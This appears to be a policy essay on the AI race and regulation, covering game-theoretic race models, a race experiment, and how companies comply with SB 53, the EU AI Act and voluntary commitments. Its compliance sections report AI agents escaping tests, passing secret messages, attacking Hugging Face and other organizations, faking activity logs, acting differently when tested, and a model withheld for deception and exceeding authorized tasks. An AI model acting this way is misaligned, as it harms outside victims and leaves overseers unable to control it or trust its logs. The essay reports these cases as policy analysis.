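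Abiri's example from medicine supports Sacks's argument more than Abiri's own. After a 1992 law and later reforms gave the FDA fixed deadlines and more resources, its median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. This shows that a government can make a regulator much faster without abolishing it. But 9.9 months is still longer than Sacks's estimate of the entire American lead. An "FDA for AI" that took that long to review a model could erase the lead, as Sacks fears, though a 30-day test would not.

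Abiri's Ernie Bot example has a similar problem. The chatbot's delayed release is evidence that China regulates AI, but also that regulation can delay a company's product by half a year. Abiri more defensibly concludes that how a government regulates matters more than whether it does. Sacks, who wants to address risks "in a targeted way", might agree, though the two would differ on whether a compulsory test before release is targeted enough.

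The third promise is security, but Abiri expects deregulation to weaken it, first by making cyberattacks and disinformation easier, then by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually by producing AI that nobody can control. Because the technology spreads quickly, a country that races ahead without safeguards soon gives its rivals the same dangerous abilities.

The most serious reply is that American rules can't prevent these harms if Chinese companies release equally capable models. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights on July 27, which would let anyone download and modify the model. Axios pointed out that American regulators can't directly control such a release. This limits what the United States can achieve by regulating alone, but loosening American rules wouldn't keep Kimi K3 off the internet either. The model that most worried American officials in 2026,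 Mythos, also came from an American company they could regulate.

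## Whether a rival rewards a government for lowering its standards

Sacks and Abiri disagree about what the United States would gain by loosening its rules. Researchers study such questions with race models, mathematical models in which rivals trade safety for speed to reach a prize first.

A race model shows which numbers matter and what someone has to believe about them to think that relaxing AI regulation benefits a government. It can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do, because nobody knows the right numbers to put into it.

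### A race between research teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race between teams of researchers, not countries, and later authors adapted the model to states. It works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
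4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that affects every team.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose a team lowers its safety level by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it does win, its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster. Teams stop lowering their safety levels when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

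s = μ / (e × n)

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 2 and an enmity of 1, two teams take every precaution. Five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 percent.

The risk changes if teams know more about each other. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second, so it takes few precautions if its lead is small. The formulas give these risks of disaster for μ = 2:

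| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners on safety. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Reducing enmity between teams never makes the race more dangerous.

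### Two governments and a minimum standard

We can apply this to regulation by replacing the teams with two governments, each of which sets a minimum safety standard for its own AI developers. This works only if developers obey the standard and do no more than it requires. Loosening the standard would not speed up developers who ignore it or who would run the same tests anyway. A government can therefore gain speed by lowering its standard only if its companies comply, so the two halves of the claim depend on each other.

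Suppose the two states compete for a prize worth 100 and start with equal chances. Each would lose 200 in a disaster, whoever caused it. If one state loosens its standard, its chance of winning rises by 20 percentage points and the risk of disaster rises by 5.

A state that loosens its standards alone has a 70 percent chance of the prize. That chance is worth 70, and subtracting the expected loss from the extra risk, 5 percent of 200, leaves 60. The other state has a 30 percent chance and faces the same extra risk, so it gets 20. If both loosen, each again has a 50 percent chance but faces 10 percentage points of extra risk, so each gets 30.

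| What a state gets | Rival keeps its standard | Rival loosens |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its standard | 50 | 20 |
| It loosens | 60 | 30 |

Each government gets 10 more by loosening its standards, whatever its rival does, so both loosen them. Each ends up with 30, instead of the 50 it would get if both kept their standards. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose loosening adds 15 points of risk instead of 5. A government that loosens alone gets 70 minus 30, or 40, which is less than the 50 it gets by keeping its standard. If its rival has already loosened, it gets 0 by keeping its standard and −10 by loosening too. Neither government loosens, even though the prize and the rival are the same.

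Loosening standards stops being worthwhile at 10 points of added risk, where 20 percent of the prize's value equals 10 percent of the disaster's harm. The choice depends on how much risk a government believes loosening would add and how bad it thinks a disaster would be. If it put the harm at 500, it would stop loosening at 4 points. Two governments could therefore agree about the race and still choose differently.

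The disagreement over whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma is partly about these numbers. Abraham, Kavner and Moon call it one in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, rejects the label and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom.

### When the rival's choice matters

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which, unlike in the example, a government's best choice often depends on what its rival does. Two states choose whether to pause or to race toward superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all economically relevant areas. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The model measures the harm from that catastrophe on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

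For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give the following:

| Cost of a catastrophe | Best choice for each state |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| From 1.6 to 8.9 | Do what the rival does |
| Above 8.9 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

If the loser still gets 30 percent of what the winner gets, the two limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Between those limits, both states would prefer a joint pause but neither wants to pause alone, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other.

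Roussel and colleagues think governments are taking the danger more seriously, which would make a pause more likely. But their evidence includes President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, which Trump revoked. They also concede that their model treats each country as a single actor. An American president facing an election might loosen rules that the country would be better off keeping. A pause on superintelligence is a far bigger step than a 30-day test, so the model is better evidence of how a rival's choice matters than of how any particular rule would fare.

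### Leaders and laggards

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a close race is dangerous when everyone's capability is public. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about states, found that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader.

In the model, two states learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The more powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but a higher risk of a disaster that hurts both states. The technology becomes completely safe once a state has fully mastered it.

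The most dangerous state in this model is a capable laggard that badly wants to win. It can't count on winning if it waits, but it has a real chance if it deploys a system it barely understands. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful version more safely, so the risk falls. A laggard too far behind to win gives up, and one that doesn't much mind losing waits.

This resembles the pattern Singer and Sheehan found in China, where the government softened its draft AI rules after ChatGPT and tightened control after DeepSeek. It fits the United States less well, because Sacks argued for light rules while believing the country was ahead. In the model, though, a leader may also take risks by deploying early to end the race before a reckless laggard causes a disaster.

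Making a technology somewhat safer can also backfire. In one of their illustrations, where enmity between the states is fairly low, both deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, both wait when one is ahead. Safety research that cut the risk from 21 percent to 16 would make each deployment safer, but it could make an eventual disaster more likely because both states might deploy instead of waiting. A government could make the same mistake if it loosened a testing rule because of a small improvement in safety.

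### What a leader loses by slowing down alone

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers whether a leading country can safely hold back while its rival keeps going. In its scenario, the follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and by copying the leader, with copying accounting for 81 percent of its progress at first. If the leader stops, the follower soon has less to copy and slows down, so it takes 12 months to close the six-month gap.

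Sacks's warning that "every month counts" may therefore overstate how much a short delay matters. In Gan's scenario, the leader can stop for almost a year without losing first place. If it pauses for 12 months and uses the time for safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80 percent to 29 percent. A pause by both countries lowers it only slightly further, to 27 percent. But a leader that pauses alone for more than a year falls behind, whereas a joint pause can last longer.

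Other results support Sacks. If the follower keeps racing, two milder domestic rules make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raise the risk for the world. One rule caps the risk a developer may take each month, and the other imposes a lag on models used for AI research, much like the wait Amodei proposed in November. Both slow the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up and have very powerful AI while knowing less about safety. So whether one country's restraint helps depends on its timing as well as its length.

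Gan's percentages come from a hypothetical scenario and are not forecasts. In that scenario, unrestrained development by the leader alone would carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the first country finishes.

### Models of companies only

Two other models from 2026 describe companies, not states. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The more firms there are, the more they spend on speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. As Dziuda explained in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News), a catastrophe would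 hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it might as well try to win.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a similar race between three developers. They take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 6 percent. If the risk from racing is 25 percent instead, the rule lowers it to about 4 percent. Each developer races because it gets the whole benefit of arriving early but counts only a third of the danger it adds.

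The models differ on how much one careful firm can slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to more caution. In Gan's scenario, if one developer slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for research only from 50 percent to 35. This reduces risk about a quarter as much as the rule would. Gan also expects the White House Accord not to slow the race, because it lets each company set its own pace.

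These results don't apply directly to states, because the remedies require someone with authority over all the players. The US government can bind every American developer to the same rule or let some of them merge, but no one has that authority over both the United States and China. An American law could slow the race between American companies while leaving the race with China in place. Officials who mention only China when they argue against such a law leave out its effect on the domestic race.

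The company models also suggest another possible reason developers asked for regulation in 2026. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may support common rules because the rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A company could want such rules for selfish reasons without trying to shut out smaller competitors.

### How people behave in a race

All these models assume that players calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) analyzes the decisions of 338 real people recruited online, each of whom played a company racing against one other participant.

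In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. An unsafe choice also earned more in that round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100, and tied players split the prize.

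A winner who had chosen unsafe in any round could lose all their earnings. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 percent chance of losing everything.

The data supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered hypotheses. Participants were no more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. Those who showed a dislike of risk in a separate test were not significantly more careful than others.

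The design may explain the first of these results. Against an opponent who always played safe, a single unsafe round won the whole prize instead of half. In a nine-round race, the chance of losing everything from that one choice differed little between the groups, at 7 percent in one and 10 percent in the other.

The clearest other pattern in the 2,888 decisions was that people copied their opponents. When the race was level and a participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the participant's odds of playing unsafe in the next round by 80 to 90 percent.

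The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for participants who were one step ahead. That result was barely significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in another. When the participant had just played unsafe and the opponent safe, the estimated odds were slightly higher for participants who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these analyses as exploratory and warn that the results don't prove what caused the choices.

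The participants are poor stand-ins for governments. They were individuals playing companies for a few minutes, with no voters, lobbyists, generals or treaties, and they could see everything their opponent had done. Their unsafe choices also put only their own earnings at risk, so the experiment leaves out the shared disaster that makes an AI race dangerous. Language models may also be poor substitutes for people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up that had them play the same game, found that they adopt extreme policies.

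The copying still suggests that loosening could spread from one country to others even if nobody has calculated that they would benefit, and that restraint could spread too. But evidence of either has to come from what governments have done.

### What the answer depends on

All these models assume that safety slows development. In the worked example, if loosening a standard raised a state's chance of winning by 5 points instead of 20, the state would gain 5 and still lose 10 to the added risk. China's record suggests that testing before release may slow development only a little. Supporters of what Abiri calls Regulation Sacrifice believe any extra speed is worth more than the safety given up for it.

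The models also usually assume a single prize. If the loser in the example got 60 instead of nothing, winning would be worth only 40 more than losing. Raising the chance of winning by 20 percentage points would then gain a state 8, less than the 10 it would lose from the added risk, so neither state would lower its standards. So it matters whether AI gives one country a lasting advantage or, as Abiri argues, spreads too quickly for a lead to last.

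Rivals can also punish each other when a contest repeats. If the original example recurred every year, a government that loosened its rules would gain 10 in the first year. Once its rival loosened its rules too, it would lose 20 in every later year compared with joint restraint. If one side can win the race for good, there may be no later year in which the other can retaliate.

Sharing the harm makes the outcome worse, but the temptation to loosen exists without it. If a disaster hurt only the country that caused it, each government in the 5-point example would still gain by loosening, and both countries would end up 10 worse off instead of 20. A government holds back because of the harm it expects to suffer itself. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adding cumulative dangers such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the race could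 create conditions for cooperation.

A government might also decide that its own rules make little difference to the danger because a rival's companies will release equally dangerous models anyway. It may then estimate that loosening adds 1 point of risk instead of 5, which reduces the harm it expects from loosening from 10 to 2. A release like Kimi K3 can therefore strengthen the case for deregulation even if American rules did nothing to help China catch up.

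The last assumption is about what rivals know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues found that more of this knowledge made teams less safe. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changed that model so that the more advanced of two states would probably win but might not. The race was then safer when both states' capabilities were public than when each state knew only its own, unless a small lead almost guaranteed victory. States compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety sharply when they learn that they are close.

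The United States and China can see each other's public models but not the ones their companies keep to themselves, which makes an agreement between them hard to enforce. Gan analyzes a pause between two countries in the same way as deterring a company from breaking a rule. In the main example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly continues without being caught. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating.

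However, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to catch up. The leader has 12 months to detect cheating and respond at the start, but less than six months two years later. More intensive monitoring can make up for this but costs more, and in Gan's example it costs more than the agreement is worth to either country after about 19 months.

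## Whether AI companies obey the rules that bind them

Models of the AI race assume that developers follow their government's safety standards. Until recently, nobody could check this for the most advanced AI because hardly any binding rules applied to it. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models only since August. The first hard case under both laws came almost immediately, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked other organizations.

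### What SB 53 requires

Besides a safety framework, SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's catastrophic-risk assessment, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Because models can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses them, the developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of the risks from internal use. This summary is due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

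The California Legislature also barred developers from using contracts or company policies to stop certain employees from reporting dangers to the Attorney General or federal authorities, and from punishing those who do. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices the same danger may not be covered. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

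These duties aren't demanding. Developers must describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but the law sets no particular standard for managing them, according to a California Assembly analysis. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 gets companies to disclose what they intend to do but doesn't verify that they do it. A more demanding law probably couldn't have passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding ones failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

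We should therefore expect nearly perfect compliance with SB 53, since a developer mostly has to do what it had already planned to do.

### Two accusations against OpenAI

The first accusation came within six weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the extra safeguards its own framework called for. OpenAI released the coding model in early February, and Sam Altman said it was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the framework. The safeguards for that level were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities.

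Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests had found no such autonomy, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

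OpenAI has also said that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. So the company wrote the rule and chose the tests that decided whether it applied. A regulator would have trouble proving a violation even if there was one. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought a breach would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

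In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI again. The group said the company had not published the risk assessments it had committed to, including for "loss of control", for its new Astra models, according to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This accusation should be easier to check than the first, because anyone can see whether a company has published a document.

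Neither accusation appears to have led to a penalty under SB 53. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation, so outsiders don't know whether it found no violation or didn't investigate.

### An attack below the reporting threshold

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

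In the summer of 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

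On the state's reading, OpenAI could have kept the attack from California officials without breaking the reporting rule. The public learned about the attack because the company chose to disclose it. OpenAI also chose what outsiders could examine. It let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, study 18 days of activity, although it had noticed something irregular in May. The researchers agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company responded.

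Seven months after SB 53 took effect, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with" the law.

Government decisions explain part of this gap. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, believes the bill would have covered the attack. But *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the attack. This fits the critics' complaint that companies help weaken the rules they later obey.

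### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on November 16.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests. OpenAI says it discovered that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. It has since admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

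The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. If Bonta wins, a court will have found that OpenAI broke binding rules, though perhaps none that legislators wrote with AI in mind. A measure of compliance that covers only AI laws would miss such a violation.

*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit seemed to target it for a problem every major AI developer has found. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents in which their agents got into other organizations' systems. But this defends OpenAI only against the charge of being unusually careless. If its conduct was illegal, its competitors may have broken the same laws.

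The complaint also alleges more direct disobedience in OpenAI's response to a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. Bonta says the company provided little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. The court has yet to decide who is right.

### The EU's code of practice and the first inquiries

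The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice on how to meet these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties are binding, so a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies.

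OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Signing or refusing to sign doesn't prove whether a company is complying with the law. In October, the Commission began to question two companies that had both signed, in what Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes as the first test of enforcement.

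The European Commission asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic about tests in which its Claude model reached the internet and attacked three organizations. It also asked whether any victims were in the EU. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

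The Commission may not have the power to punish either company for the attacks, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. Lawyers quoted in October disputed whether the Act covers such attacks, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

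If the skeptical lawyers are right, both companies may have obeyed the EU's rules while their agents hacked four other organizations. They may also have obeyed SB 53's reporting rule. Legislators in the EU and California wrote most of their rules for released models, but the most serious incidents of 2026 happened before release.

Some companies fight binding rules in court. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to disclose their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In April 2026 it sued to stop Colorado from enforcing its AI Act (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*). A company can sue over a rule and still obey it, and one that planned to ignore the rule would have less reason to pay lawyers to challenge it. But if xAI wins, the rule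 will no longer bind its competitors either, without any company breaking it or any legislature repealing it.

### Hiring audits in New York City

The best count of who obeys an AI law covers employers, not AI developers. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to notify job applicants, get an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, and publish the results.

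In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Fewer than 5 percent of the employers had posted an audit.

However, nobody knows how many employers should have published an audit. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and each employer decides whether its tool qualifies. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, or it may have decided that the law doesn't apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit can't be counted as a violation.

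In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while state auditors found 17 potential violations at the same companies. The fine for a first violation is at most $500, so probably few employers feared getting caught.

Frontier developers are much more visible than ordinary employers, and SB 53's penalties are larger. But the New York case suggests that a lack of punishment is not good evidence of compliance. SB 53 shares one of the weaknesses that Wright and colleagues identified, since OpenAI and the Midas Project also disagreed about whether a requirement applied.

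### Chips that fit under the limit

A company can comply with a rule and still defeat its purpose. In October 2022 the United States began to require a license to sell China chips that reached two limits, one on computing power and the other, 600 gigabytes a second, on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later offered them the H800, a version of its more powerful H100 that also exchanged data more slowly.

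These chips were powerful enough to train a competitive model. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and V3 was the basis for the model that alarmed American investors in early 2025.

In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the data-speed limit, which meant both chips now needed a license. It also added new limits on computing power. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose total processing performance of 2,368 was just under one of the new limits, 2,400. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off in this way, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025, and it relented within months.

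Nvidia complied with the law when it designed these chips. But the rule was meant to keep China from training frontier models, and Nvidia's compliance did less to prevent that than the officials who wrote it had hoped. Each time, officials had to decide whether to close the gap in the rule, and the longer they waited, the more chips Nvidia could sell. It is hard to say whether this makes the company or the government the weaker party.

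Some smaller traders broke the export rules. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia would risk far more than a small trader by smuggling, because it depends on the Commerce Department for its export licenses. Its engineers can also design chips that are legal to export.

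### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

Researchers know more about whether companies keep voluntary commitments than about whether they obey binding rules, because the commitments are older and more companies made them. Sixteen companies had signed the White House commitments by 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and graded each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

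The average score was just over 50 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights from theft, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that promise, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company might guard its model weights well and say little about it, because describing its defenses could help a thief. But the companies had promised to earn the public's trust, and outsiders can't verify that a company kept its promises if it doesn't disclose what it did.

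Companies made a second set of promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 of them agreed to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models by the Paris summit in February 2025. Four more joined later. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

The 12 companies that did publish safety frameworks made few detailed commitments. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that matched the best of the other frameworks on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Few companies said how much risk they would accept or at what point they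 would stop development.

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, which campaigns for AI safety, still thought the frameworks had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits.

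The timing suggests that companies took an old promise more seriously once a law required them to keep it. This supports the first half of the claim, but only for the duty to publish a document, which is easy for companies to fulfill and for regulators to check.

### Do companies relax their own rules?

Hobbes argued that a sovereign can't bind itself, and his argument also applies to a company that makes a voluntary commitment. Judging whether companies keep to their rules more firmly than governments therefore requires looking at what companies do with rules they can change on their own.

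Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in February 2025. In the blog post about the change, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika described a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it. American officials use almost the same words to defend looser regulation.

Two months later, OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to acknowledge the change publicly. In the terms of Roussel and colleagues' race model, OpenAI reserved the right to copy its rival.

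Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safety measures for them. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework, replaced that promise with a narrower commitment to delay development if Anthropic both led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were pushing ahead.

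A company that is behind could never trigger the new commitment, however dangerous its model. The argument for this is that if Anthropic stops and a less careful rival continues, the world may be no safer, and Anthropic loses its influence over how the industry develops. But Sacks makes the same argument against strict American rules, with China as the less careful rival. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse course.

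SB 53 was already in force but probably did little to prevent this change, because it lets developers amend their frameworks. Anthropic had also published a separate document to comply with the law, described in its *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). A promise made only in a company's voluntary policy may never become binding.

OpenAI provided the main counterexample in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users authorized, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests,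 WSJ reports* (2026).

OpenAI withheld the model even though no American law required it to and its competitors were still releasing theirs. This is better evidence than a published policy, because the company gave up a product that was nearly ready to sell. Reputation seems to be a poor guide to which promises a company will keep, since OpenAI did this after the Midas Project had twice accused it of breaking its commitments, while Anthropic, which has a better reputation for safety, had loosened its own.

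But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. California was already investigating it over the Hugging Face attack, and Bonta served his subpoena the day after Reuters reported the decision. A deceptive model might also have driven away business customers. The delay was short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). Holding back one model for a month or two is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause Anthropic had once promised.

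Companies therefore seem to relax their own rules under competition for much the same reasons as governments, and they can do it faster because they don't need a vote. The claim that companies comply better than governments hold firm compares companies facing rules they can't change with governments facing rules they can. Much of the difference may come from this power to change the rules rather than from better behavior by companies.

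Companies may be under even more pressure than governments. A government worries mainly about a foreign rival, while a developer also competes with several others in its own country, some only weeks or months behind.

### When a clean record is false

Most of this evidence comes from what companies publish or choose to report, and Volkswagen shows how misleading that can be. From 2009 it sold diesel cars in the United States that passed the official emissions tests because their software detected the tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

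A survey of carmakers' compliance in 2012 would have counted Volkswagen as compliant. In 2014, researchers working with West Virginia University reported emissions they had measured with portable equipment while driving, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had cheated on emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software it used to cheat.

An AI developer could cheat on a safety test in the same way, but it could also submit false evidence without knowing it. Some models behave differently when they detect they are being tested. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs, so a safety report based on those logs could have been wrong even if everyone at the company was honest.

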